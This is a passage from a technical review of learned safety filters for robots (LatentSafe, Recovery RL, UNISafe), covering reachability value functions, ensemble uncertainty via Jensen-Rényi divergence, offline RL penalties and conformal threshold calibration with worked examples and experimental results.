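*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that standard updates look only one step ahead. Each update carries information about a fall back by a single state, and it relies on an estimate of the next state's value that is usually poor early in training. The paper's method instead takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, 100 on average in the main setting. It also includes the estimated value of the state after those steps, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. One parameter keeps the update a contraction and another controls how far ahead it looks, so the two goals no longer compete. The paper reports more accurate boundaries and margins than one-step learning on simulated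 and real humanoid robots. The value function describes how safe a given controller is, not how safe the best possible controller would be, so it can raise an alarm but does not supply a fallback policy.

### The switching rule

Once V is known, the fallback policy is to choose the action whose next state has the highest safety value. The safety filter executes

- the task policy's action a, if V(F(s, a)) > ε,
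- the fallback policy's action, otherwise.

In theory the threshold ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in the block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for numerical errors and delays.

The rule evaluates the state that the action would lead to. Suppose the agent in the example is in state 2 and the task policy proposes a step down. The rule blocks the step because V(1) = −1, while the agent can still stay in state 2. A filter that checked only the current state would allow the step because V(2) = 1.5, and the agent would enter state 1, where it can no longer avoid failure. The rule allows a step down from state 3 because it leads to state 2. If ε were raised to 1.6, however, the filter would block that step too, even though state 2 is safe.

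With an exact value function, this rule never lets the agent fail. From any safe state, some action leads to another safe state. The filter either allows such an action or substitutes one, and the same argument applies at the next step. As Wang and colleagues state, the guarantee holds only if the system starts inside a set where the fallback policy can keep it, so no filter can protect an agent that starts in state 1.

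They also note that if the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, control switches back and forth between the two policies and the motion becomes jerky. The filter described earlier that picks the closest acceptable action avoids these jumps.

### Training in imagination

To learn V by trial and error, the agent has to visit states near failure many times. In LatentSafe, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, these visits happen inside the world model. The model's prediction of the next latent state replaces the dynamics F, and the failure classifier provides the margin. The world model and the classifier stay fixed while the safety value function and the fallback policy are trained.

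For tasks in which the robot's actions are continuous, such as moving an arm, the training uses two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates the safety value. The other, the actor, chooses actions and becomes the fallback policy. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a random observation from the recorded data and encode it as a latent state.
2. Let the actor choose an action, let the world model predict the next latent state, and continue in this way to produce an imagined rollout.
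3. At each imagined step, compute the right-hand side of the discounted equation and move the critic's estimate towards it.
4. Adjust the actor so that its actions lead to states with higher estimated values.

The rollouts start from recorded observations because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to anything a camera could produce. They also have to be short, since the model's errors grow as it makes predictions from its own output. In the car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each rollout after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds of driving. The critic's estimate at the last state stands in for everything after it, so the filter can still account for what happens beyond 25 steps.

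The car experiment also allowed a comparison with the true unsafe set, which could be computed on a grid because the state had only three variables (two for position and one for heading). The car drove at 1 m/s, could go straight or turn at a fixed rate in either direction, and had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m. LatentSafe used images and the heading, after training its world model on 2,000 runs of random driving. A second filter was trained with the same reinforcement learning method but received the exact position, dynamics and margin.

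LatentSafe, the image-based filter, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for the filter with exact information. It passed only 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the other filter, but raised more false alarms. The researchers then tested both fallback policies from 250 starting states where the exact controller could guarantee safety. LatentSafe's policy kept the car safe in 240 of these tests and the other filter's policy in 246. The image-based filter therefore performed only slightly worse here, although the task was simple and there was plenty of data. LatentSafe's ten crashes also show that classifying states accurately does not guarantee a good fallback policy.

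For the Skittles robot, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. This policy spilled sweets from an ordinary open bag in 11 of 15 runs, often emptying about 85% of it. With the LatentSafe filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. A policy trained on careful demonstrations dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not hinder competent behaviour.

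### Recovery RL and the probability of failure

The division between a task policy and a policy that steps in for safety is older than world-model filters. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used it to reduce accidents while a robot was still learning its task. Their critic does not look for the worst moment. It estimates a discounted probability of failure,

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)],

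where c is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over what may happen next. If Q exceeds a threshold for the task policy's action, a recovery policy trained to minimise Q takes over.

Before the robot starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations, which are easy to produce on purpose, for example by steering the robot into a wall. Both keep learning during the task, as does the task policy. Suppose the task policy proposes a yank and the recovery policy executes a slow retreat instead. If the robot stores this as "retreat, no progress", the task policy learns nothing about yanking and will propose it again. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store it as "yank, no progress". Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

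The Recovery RL paper tests its method in six simulated domains: two open areas with obstacles, two mazes (one seen only through images), and two tasks in which an arm must lift a red block from among others without toppling any. In the harder block task, a second arm also moves in and out of the way. The paper compares the method with five earlier ones that train a single policy for both reward and safety, and with one that ignores safety. By the paper's measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, it was about 3 times better, but that test included only two other methods, with three runs of each method.

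The measure is the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid division by zero. When violations are rare, a single one changes the score greatly. With 999 successes, a method with no violations scores 1,000 and a method with one violation scores 500. A score 20 times higher therefore does not mean one-twentieth as many violations. The cumulative counts are easier to interpret, and they show Recovery RL among the safest methods in every simulated domain.

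In experiments on the simpler block task, performance dropped sharply without the initial training on the recorded failures, but much less when the researchers switched off later updates of the critic and recovery policy. The full data set had 20,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), of which only 363 contained a violation. The method still worked well with 1,000 transitions but performed much worse with fewer.

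Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the simpler block task, it was in control in 95% to 98% of violations, depending on the version. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the fall. The figures don't show whether the critic detected the danger too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger each time. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the block result encouraging because a robot that reliably detects danger could call a person for help.

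### Expected cost against worst moment

A discounted probability combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen. In one version for the simpler block task, the discount factor was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.25. A fall that is certain to happen in four steps scores 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, the same as a 42% chance of a fall at the next step. If the fall is five steps away, the score is 0.24, which is below the threshold. Increasing the discount factor gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that beyond some point, so many states scored high that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

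The score also depends on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose the agent in the four-state example steps down from state 2 half the time and otherwise stays. With a discount of 0.75, the critic gives state 2 a risk of 0.45, which is above the threshold. The state's safety value is 1.5, because a careful agent can stay there indefinitely. In Recovery RL, the risk estimate should fall as the recovery policy improves, but until then the filter may forbid states that a better policy could handle.

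Nakamura and colleagues compared the two objectives directly in their block-lifting simulation. Their baseline, SQRL, used the same kind of risk critic as Recovery RL, and its policy chose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. They trained it in the same world model with the same failure classifier, so the comparison isolates the training objective fairly well. The unfiltered task policy was the one with the tuned penalty. Each row covers 50 runs.

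| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled a block in 10 runs with LatentSafe and 11 with the stricter SQRL filter, so the two were about equally safe. But it completed the task in 40 runs with LatentSafe and only 4 with the stricter SQRL filter. Halving SQRL's threshold reduced accidents by three and successful lifts by 30. This fits how SQRL's score combines the likelihood of a failure with its delay, since a lower threshold makes the filter react to both less likely and more distant failures. However, the experiment covers only one task and two SQRL thresholds, and the robot still toppled a block in one run in five with LatentSafe.

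When the world model's predictions involve chance, LatentSafe's equation still uses the average value of the possible next states. Suppose an action from state 2 leads to state 0 one time in five and otherwise leaves the tower standing in state 2. The average is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would allow a 20% chance of a fall. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a stricter version from control theory, in which an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful disturbance at every step and the agent has to stay safe against it. Planning for the worst can rule out every action. If the opponent in the example could push the agent down by one state at each step, no state would be safe, because the agent cannot climb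 back up.

Besides changing the objective, LatentSafe trains entirely on recorded data and imagined rollouts. Recovery RL kept learning on the real robot, which caused some failures there but let it correct a wrong estimate when the robot hit something. LatentSafe cannot make such corrections. LatentSafe also trains its fallback policy without reference to any task, so one filter could supervise a person and two learned policies on the Skittles robot.

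### How the errors add up

The proof that the switching rule never lets the agent fail uses the exact value function. A learned filter has errors in the margin, in the predicted dynamics and in the value function trained on both. Suppose the learned margin is off by at most e. Suppose also that each one-step prediction error changes the safety value of the next state by at most d, and that the trained value function misses its own equation by at most r. Then the final value is off by at most

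e + (γd + r) / (1 − γ).

The margin error enters only once because taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges a difference. The other errors recur at every step of the look-ahead, multiplied by γ each time, and add up to the factor 1/(1 − γ). A high γ therefore magnifies these errors, though it also lets the filter anticipate a slow fall. With e = 0.1, d = 0.002, r = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.4, of which the two per-step errors contribute three quarters. With γ = 0.9, it would be 0.13.

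A threshold above zero can absorb errors of this size. If every value were accurate to within 0.4, a filter with ε = 0.4 would never allow an action that leads into the unsafe set. But e and d are worst cases over all states, and nobody can guarantee their size where data are missing. When the world model of Seo and colleagues moved the car out of the purple rectangle, d was as large as the difference between a crash and open road, which is too large for any sensible threshold to cover.

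Nakamura and colleagues saw a physical version of this when they replaced the Skittles with M&Ms. They replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and when a black cloth covered the table, but not from bags of classic or peanut M&Ms. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill. The M&M bags are stiffer and have a papery texture. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised them as bags of sweets, while the world model kept predicting the motion of a Skittles bag.

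Maximisation makes this worse because it favours actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose an agent in a doomed state can choose between ten actions, all with a true value of −0.1, and the critic is off by 0.2 upwards or downwards at random. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one action looks safe. The update then passes that inflated value back to earlier states. Thananjeyan and colleagues guard against this by training two critics and using the more pessimistic estimate. This reduces the effect of random errors, but two critics trained on the same misleading data can be wrong in the same direction.

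A network can be designed so that, however badly it is trained, it never marks a position inside a known obstacle as safe. The exact safety value never exceeds the margin, so Derajić computes the margin directly from the obstacles and trains a network to predict only how much to subtract, with an output that cannot be negative. The network can still subtract too little. For the car that needs 10 m to stop, it should subtract 10 m at that speed. If it subtracts only 7 m when the car is 8 m from the wall, the result is +1 and the filter lets the car drive on into a collision.

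Even this limited protection doesn't fully apply to the Jenga arm, because its margin is a classifier's output. Nakamura and colleagues therefore claim no formal assurance for LatentSafe. They write that even a perfect solution of the equation would only cover failures as the trained model represents them.

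## How is the constraint extended to failures nobody has seen?

In the driving example of Seo and colleagues, no training run entered the purple rectangle, and the world model wrongly predicted that a car steering into it would jump to a safe spot. One such error can make a large part of the filter wrong, because the predicted jump gives the rectangle a positive safety value and training then passes that value back to the states in front of it. If the car is about to hit the grey circle and the rectangle lies beside it, the fallback policy may also learn to avoid the circle by driving into the rectangle.

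During training, UNISafe estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction at every imagined step. It counts a step as a failure if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, even if the predicted state looks safe.

### Models that agree only where there are data

The uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same data from different random starts. All of them have to fit the recordings, but their predictions can differ on other inputs. Suppose the recordings contain the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and the outcome equals the input each time. The formulas x and x³ both fit these recordings exactly. For an input of 0.5, their predictions are close, at 0.5 and 0.125, but for an input of 2 they predict 2 and 8. This larger gap shows that the data do not determine the outcome at 2, and it can be calculated without knowing the true outcome.

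Each member of UNISafe's ensemble is a small neural network that takes a latent state z and an action a. For every number in the next latent state it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training compares this with z′, the value that the encoder computed from the images recorded one step later, and minimises

(z′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

The variance lets a member represent noise. If its predictions typically miss by 2, the squared error is 4. A variance of 1 gives a loss of 4, a variance of 100 gives 4.6, and a variance of 4 gives 2.4. The loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error, so the variances come to describe the scatter in the recordings, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The differences between members reflect the epistemic part.

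Seo and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks for the car and five for the Jenga arm, and kept them separate from the world model. An ensemble of complete world models would be harder to train, because each model learns its latent states and its predictions at the same time, so the prediction targets keep changing. They also found that the world model's own predicted variances did not describe the noise well. The separate networks take little time to run. In the hardware tests of *When World Models Lie*, one control step took 17.4 milliseconds with UNISafe and 18.1 with LatentSafe, the filter without an uncertainty estimate.

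The ensemble measures only how much its members disagree, which Seo and colleagues concede may differ from the world model's error. The members can also all agree on a wrong prediction.

### Why the score needs the action

Checking only whether the predicted state resembles the training data would miss the case that UNISafe has to catch. When the imagined car jumps out of the rectangle, it lands on ordinary road that appears in many recordings, so the predicted state looks familiar. But no recording shows a car at the edge of the rectangle steering into it.

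UNISafe scores the latent state and action together, as the pair (z, a), because a gentle pull and a sideways shove can start from the same picture of the tower, and only the shove should get a high score. Seo and colleagues tested this with density models, which estimate how common something is in the training data. A filter that used the density of the latent state alone passed 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 12% for one that used the density of state and action together.

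The warning may last only one step, because every prediction after the jump starts from a familiar state. Averaging over a 20-step rollout would reduce it to a twentieth of its size, but the safety value preserves it by taking the minimum over time.

### Disagreement without the noise

The ensemble's outputs must be combined into a single number, and an obvious choice is the total variance of the pooled predictions. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) splits this total into the average of the members' variances, which measures noise, and the variance of their means, which measures disagreement. A filter that thresholds the total therefore responds to noise as well as disagreement.

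UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) had used for the opposite purpose. The agent in that paper looked for the actions on which its models disagreed most, because it could learn most from them. The divergence is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The divergence is zero when all the models predict the same distribution, even a wide one, and large when each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, because the averaged prediction is then much wider than the separate ones.

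With the usual Shannon entropy, this difference has no exact formula for Gaussian predictions. Shyam and colleagues therefore switched to the quadratic Rényi entropy, −log ∫ p(x)² dx, which has one. For K members with means μᵢ and covariances Σᵢ, the divergence is

D = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ] + (1/K) Σᵢ log Gᵢᵢ,

where the sums run over the members and

Gᵢⱼ = |Σᵢ + Σⱼ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ)).

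G is large when two predictions overlap and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. For two members that predict a single number with the same variance σ² and means a distance Δ apart, the formula reduces to

D = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−Δ² / (4σ²))).

With Δ = 2 and σ² = 1, the exponential is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so D = 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. If σ² rises to 4 and Δ stays at 2, the exponential is e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, and D falls to 0.12.

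| Gap between means | Variance of each member | Variance of the means | Total variance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 0.69 |

The total variance is higher in the second row than in the third, so ranking by it would flag a noisy outcome on which both members agree before one on which they disagree.

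The divergence is also smaller for the same gap between predictions when the noise is larger. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), for nearly Gaussian predictions it depends roughly on the ratio of the spread of the means to the typical predicted variance. Two predictions a centimetre apart differ greatly if a block normally lands within a millimetre of the same place, but hardly at all if it normally scatters over several centimetres.

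The need for this adjustment is debatable. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores uncertainty by the variance of the means alone, arguing that an ensemble learns to agree even about noisy outcomes. This is true when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, noise pushes the means apart. Suppose two members each learn an action from their own ten recordings. The typical squared gap between their means is 2σ²/10, which is 0.2 if the outcome has variance 1 and 0.8 if it has variance 4. The variance of the means would make the noisier action look four times as unfamiliar, although both were recorded equally often. In the divergence, the σ² cancels, so both actions score about 0.02. Recordings of failures are the scarcest part of the data, so the adjustment seems worthwhile here.

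The score for two equally noisy members is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, however far apart their predictions are. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the Shannon version of the divergence equals the information one expects to gain from seeing the outcome. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines epistemic uncertainty similarly, as what the true outcome would reveal about the model. When two members are equally credible and make clearly different predictions, one observation shows which is right. That observation provides one bit of information, or log 2 nats, and a wider gap between the predictions doesn't increase it. With five members, the maximum is log 5 ≈ 1.61.

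These small values don't carry over directly to a robot. The Jenga arm's latent state has 1,536 numbers, and the differences between members in each number add up inside the exponential. If two members differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every number, the exponent is −1,536 × 0.01 / 4 = −3.84 and the divergence is 0.67. The threshold therefore has to come from data, and Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction on held-out runs so that most familiar transitions fall below it.

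The quadratic version has a small flaw that the Shannon version lacks. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 1 and 100, the formula gives −0.09, which is lower than the score for two identical predictions.

### From a score to a failure set

UNISafe attaches the score to the state that the transition leads to. If the agent takes action a in latent state z, the next state carries the uncertainty u = D(z, a) along with its latent vector. The OOD failure set contains every transition whose u exceeds the threshold, here written θ. The margin function becomes

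ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(θ − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty is too high. The rest of the training is the same as in LatentSafe, with ℓ̃ in place of ℓ.

UNISafe trains the value function on the new margin, so the unsafe set also includes the states from which the robot can no longer avoid an unfamiliar region. For example, Seo and colleagues' simulated car drives at 1 m/s and turns at no more than 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. If it heads straight for a wide region that no recording covers, it has to start turning about 0.8 m before the edge. Leaving the training unchanged and stopping the robot whenever the score crosses the threshold would repeat the mistake of forbidding only the failure set, because the car would by then be too close to turn away.

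The trained value function does not receive u as an input, so uncertainty affects it only through the margins used in training. At run time, the filter therefore hands control to the fallback policy if the uncertainty of the task policy's action exceeds θ, or if the predicted next state has too low a safety value. The value check alone would miss the jump out of the rectangle, since the landing spot is safe.

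### One unvisited state

The four-state tower from the previous section shows how the unsafe set grows if we add a state 4, in which the tower is twisted. When the tower is tipping (state 1), the arm can either let it fall or shove it sideways, which leads to state 4. No recording contains a twisted tower, and the classifier happens to give it a margin of 2. The world model predicts that the tower will stand upright again after state 4.

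Let the shove have an uncertainty of 0.6 and every familiar transition 0.05, with θ = 0.3 and κ = 10. Leaving out the discount, the safety values are:

| State | Learned margin | Predicted options | Value without uncertainty | Value with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fallen) | −1 | stay | −1 | −1 |
| 1 (tipping) | 0.5 | fall to 0, or shove to 4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 (leaning) | 1.5 | stay, or step down to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
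| 3 (upright) | 2.5 | stay, or step down to 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 (twisted) | 2 | jump to 3 | 2 | −3 |

Without the uncertainty term, the unsafe set is {0}. The shove looks like a rescue, so the tipping tower in state 1 counts as safe. If the task policy proposes a step down from state 2, a filter with a switching threshold of 0.4 allows it, and the fallback policy then relies on a rescue that nobody has tried. With the uncertainty term, state 4 gets the margin 10 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −3. The shove no longer helps, state 1 gets its correct value of −1, and the filter blocks the step while the tower can still stay in state 2. The unsafe set is now {0, 1, 4}. Marking the unvisited state 4 as unsafe also made state 1 unsafe, and state 1 leads to a failure that the recordings did contain.

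State 4 might be harmless, and the filter would then forbid it unnecessarily. The filter can also unnecessarily forbid states that are well recorded. If the operators had never let a leaning tower stand still, staying in state 2 would be unfamiliar too. The arm would then have no trusted way to remain there, and state 2 would join the unsafe set. How far the set grows depends on how many safe actions the recordings include, as well as which failures they miss.

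If the constant κ is too small, the filter can block even familiar transitions. With κ = 1, a familiar transition has a margin of at most 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so a filter that switches at 0.4 would block every action. With κ = 10, the limit is 2.5, which changes nothing in the example.

The size of the margin also affects how far ahead the filter can detect a problem. Suppose the uncertainty exceeds the threshold θ by only 0.005, which gives a margin of −0.05 with κ = 10. If the states leading up to the problem have a margin of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value is negative for only the last 9 steps before the problem, compared with 109 steps for a margin of −1. Seo and colleagues reduce this effect by raising the discount factor to 0.9999 during training. When they derive the run-time checks, they also assign a margin of −κ to every transition above the threshold, however small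 the excess.

Finally, κ determines whether the fallback policy chooses a known failure or an unknown outcome when those are the only options. In state 1, the certain fall has a value of −1 and the shove has a value of −3, so the policy lets the tower fall. With κ = 3, the shove would have a value of −0.9, and the policy would try it.

### When the fallback policy is uncertain too

A fallback policy learned from the same data can itself end up in an unfamiliar situation, for example if the cameras show a scene unlike any in training. Seo and colleagues therefore add a rule that halts the robot. The filter executes

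- the task policy's action, if it passes both checks,
- the fallback policy's action, if the task policy's action fails and the fallback action has an uncertainty of at most θ,
- no action, otherwise.

Seo and colleagues reason that the filter should never have to choose an action whose outcome it cannot predict. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, either the robot started outside the familiar region or the filter failed to keep it inside. In both cases, they want the robot to stop and call a person.

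Doing nothing works for an arm beside a standing tower, because the tower stays up when the arm stops, but it would not help once the tower is tipping. The simulated car moves at constant speed and cannot stop, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. Such machines need a better option in the third case, such as a separate emergency controller. The rule also applies only after the filter has rejected the task policy's action, so it offers no protection when the ensemble is confidently wrong.

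### Keeping to common states

In an earlier paper, *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), Kang, Gradu and colleagues proposed a related idea that uses no recorded failures. They train a density model P(s, a) on the recordings and keep the agent where the density stays above a limit. They point out that checking the density at each step is not enough. Suppose action A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2 and lets the agent continue at 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, a step-by-step check allows both actions, but an agent that takes A is bound to break the limit at the next step.

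Their remedy is to compute the lowest density the agent will meet if it chooses its later actions well:

G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(F(s, a), a′)}.

Reversing the signs gives the safety Bellman equation with log P in place of the margin. The limit of 0.1 corresponds to G = 2.3, so the rule forbids action A (G = 4.6) and allows action B (G = 1.6).

Kang and colleagues say that they aim to keep learned models reliable, and that physical safety is a separate goal. Used as a safety constraint, their method treats rarity as a sign of danger. A density limit alone might rule out a careful way of freeing a block because it is unusual, and allow a fall that appears in 90 of 720 runs because it is fairly common. The density also changes with the mix of recordings. If 100 of 1,000 recorded steps show a certain pull, adding 9,000 steps in which the arm does nothing reduces the pull's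 share of the data from 10% to 1%, although the recordings of the pull are as informative as before.

How the data were collected also affects where the agent can stay at high density. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals away from its resting point when left alone. Recordings of small random actions cover a large area densely, but the agent can stay at high density only in a tiny part of it, because small actions can't stop the spiral. With recordings of a controller that holds the system steady, the agent can stay at high density in almost all of the dense area.

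Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, apply the idea of staying near familiar data to camera images. Their filter changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep a score, called a barrier function, from dropping too fast. The score is high for familiar states, so the filter steers the system away from unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that the system is not guaranteed to stay in familiar states, because there is no proof that a suitable action always exists.

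### Learning from successes alone

A team could also train only on successful runs and treat anything that looks different as unsafe. It would then not need to cause failures, such as toppling a tower, to collect training data. Seo and colleagues describe in-distribution barrier functions as an example of this approach.

Uncertainty can be enough to find the safe region if the successes cover nearly all of it. In one of Seo and colleagues' driving tests, the car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line, and the data contained 1,000 runs that never left this strip. The runs filled the strip, so the edge of the data was also the edge of the safe region, and UNISafe recovered it from uncertainty alone.

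Successful Jenga runs show a narrow range of competent movements, and many clumsy movements outside that range do no harm. A filter trained only on successes treats these unfamiliar movements as dangerous. It can also miss real failures. If every recorded pull left the tower standing, all members of an ensemble may predict the same outcome for a slightly harder pull that would topple it. The uncertainty estimate then stays low, and the data contain no failures to correct the prediction. Seo and colleagues trained such a filter on 1,500 successful runs of a simulated block-pulling task, and it let through more failures than UNISafe did.

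### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. The policy also tends to pick unrecorded actions whose values are overestimated, and the usual remedy is some form of pessimism.

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, subtracts a multiple λ of the model's uncertainty from the reward. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty. If the diagonal yank and the slow pull from the Jenga example above have rewards of 5 and 3 and uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.05, then with λ = 0.5 the yank scores 4.7 and the slow pull 2.98, so the policy chooses the yank. Reversing the order requires a λ above about 3.6, and a larger reward for the yank would require a larger λ. Seo and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty of 0.5 times the Jensen-Rényi divergence, and the policy still failed in most runs.

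MOPO's measure of uncertainty can also make an outcome look dangerous when it is only noisy. Seo and colleagues describe the measure as the largest variance that any member predicts. In the earlier table, it is 4 for the noisy outcome on which the members agree and 1 for the outcome on which they are 10 apart.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does without an uncertainty estimate. It adds a term to the critic's loss for each recorded state:

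log Σₐ exp Q(z, a) − average of Q(z, a) over the recorded actions.

Suppose there are two actions, one recorded and one not, both with a value of 1. The term is then log(e + e) − 1 = 0.69. If the unrecorded action's value drops to −1, the term falls to 0.13, so training pushes that value down whether or not the action is dangerous. If the recorded action's value also rises to 3, the term falls further, to 0.02. CQL therefore penalises unrecorded actions as if they were dangerous, and it favours recorded ones, including the clumsy pulls in the failed runs. The rest of the loss only partly offsets this.

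Such a compromise may do little harm with ordinary rewards, because the policy depends only on which action has the highest value. But a safety filter depends on which values are negative, and once a penalty has shifted the values up or down, zero no longer marks the edge of the unsafe set. When Seo and colleagues turned CQL into a safety filter, they had to choose a new cut-off from separate data. COMBO, a later method, applies the same kind of penalty to transitions generated by a world model. Because it does not measure how reliable each transition is, it penalises accurate predictions along with invented ones. UNISafe also lowers values, but only by adding failures at particular transitions, so zero still marks the edge of the unsafe set.

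Liu and colleagues instead delete unreliable rollouts from the training data. They flag an imagined state if its uncertainty is well above the average for that step of the rollout, and they discard the rollout if too many of its states are flagged. This suits their aim of stopping false predictions from corrupting a task policy, but it would not be enough for a safety filter. Discarding every rollout that entered the purple rectangle would remove the false rescue, and with it the evidence that the rectangle is safe, but it wouldn't teach the filter to avoid the rectangle. The critic would have no data there, so its value for the rectangle would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

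### Random outcomes that are dangerous

Because UNISafe ignores noise by design, it can miss dangers that come from chance alone. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies a car whose steering reverses direction at random. With enough recordings, every member of an ensemble predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, so the divergence is close to zero, even though a right turn near an obstacle may become a left turn into it. Like LatentSafe, UNISafe averages over the possible outcomes, so it can rate the turn as safe.

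Their method adds the imaginary opponent described earlier but lets it choose only plausible next states. Driving straight past the obstacle is safe for this car, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. But an opponent without limits could still choose a next state in which the car swerves, so the filter would forbid driving straight. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require the opponent's predictions to stay close to the world model's, and they set the permitted distance using held-out runs.

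They also reject next states that look unlike the training data, using a density model of the latent state alone. This kind of check fails to detect the jump out of the rectangle, but it makes sense here because its purpose is to stop the opponent from producing states that no camera could have recorded. A familiar state reached by an impossible jump would still pass, so the check cannot replace a score for the transition.

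## What do the guarantees cover?

UNISafe counts a transition as a failure when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold θ, which Seo and colleagues set by conformal prediction. This step gives the method its only formal guarantee, a limit on how often familiar data cause a false alarm. The guarantee has a short proof and few assumptions, but it does not limit how often the robot fails.

### A threshold from ranks

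Conformal prediction works with any score that measures how poorly a data point fits a model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. For a threshold on a single score, it comes down to three steps:

1. Set aside N data points that the model did not see in training, and compute their scores. These points are the calibration data.
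2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up.

A new data point then scores at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, if N = 30 and α = 0.1, then (1 − α)(N + 1) is 27.9, which rounds up to k = 28. If all 31 scores, old and new, come from the same source and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 31. It is below the 28th smallest old score exactly when it ranks among the lowest 28, which has a probability of 28/31, or 90.3%.

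The proof holds for any neural network and any shape of distribution, provided the old and new points are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but hourly temperatures on a warming morning are not, because the latest one is probably the highest.

The calibration set must also be large enough. With eight points and α = 0.1, k would be 9, and there is no ninth score to use as the threshold.

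### One score per run

The steps of a Jenga run depend on each other. A block that sits at an odd angle will probably still do so a fifteenth of a second later, when the cameras take the next picture. Thirty runs of 20 seconds contain 9,000 steps, but they don't provide 9,000 independent scores. Seo and colleagues therefore give each run a single score and treat the runs as the data points.

This requires two error rates: α_trans, the share of steps within a run that may exceed the threshold, and α_cal, the share of runs that may break this limit. Both are 0.10 for Jenga, with 30 calibration runs.

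For each run, the calibration computes the 90th percentile of the uncertainty across steps, which in a run of 300 steps is the 270th smallest value. It then sets θ to the 28th smallest of the 30 results. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, a new run of the same kind as the recordings will have uncertainty at or below θ in at least 90% of its steps.

In a 300-step run that meets the limit, as many as 30 steps, or two seconds, may still set off the alarm. The other 10% of runs have no limit. With these two allowances combined, the average share of familiar steps above the threshold is, in the worst case, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

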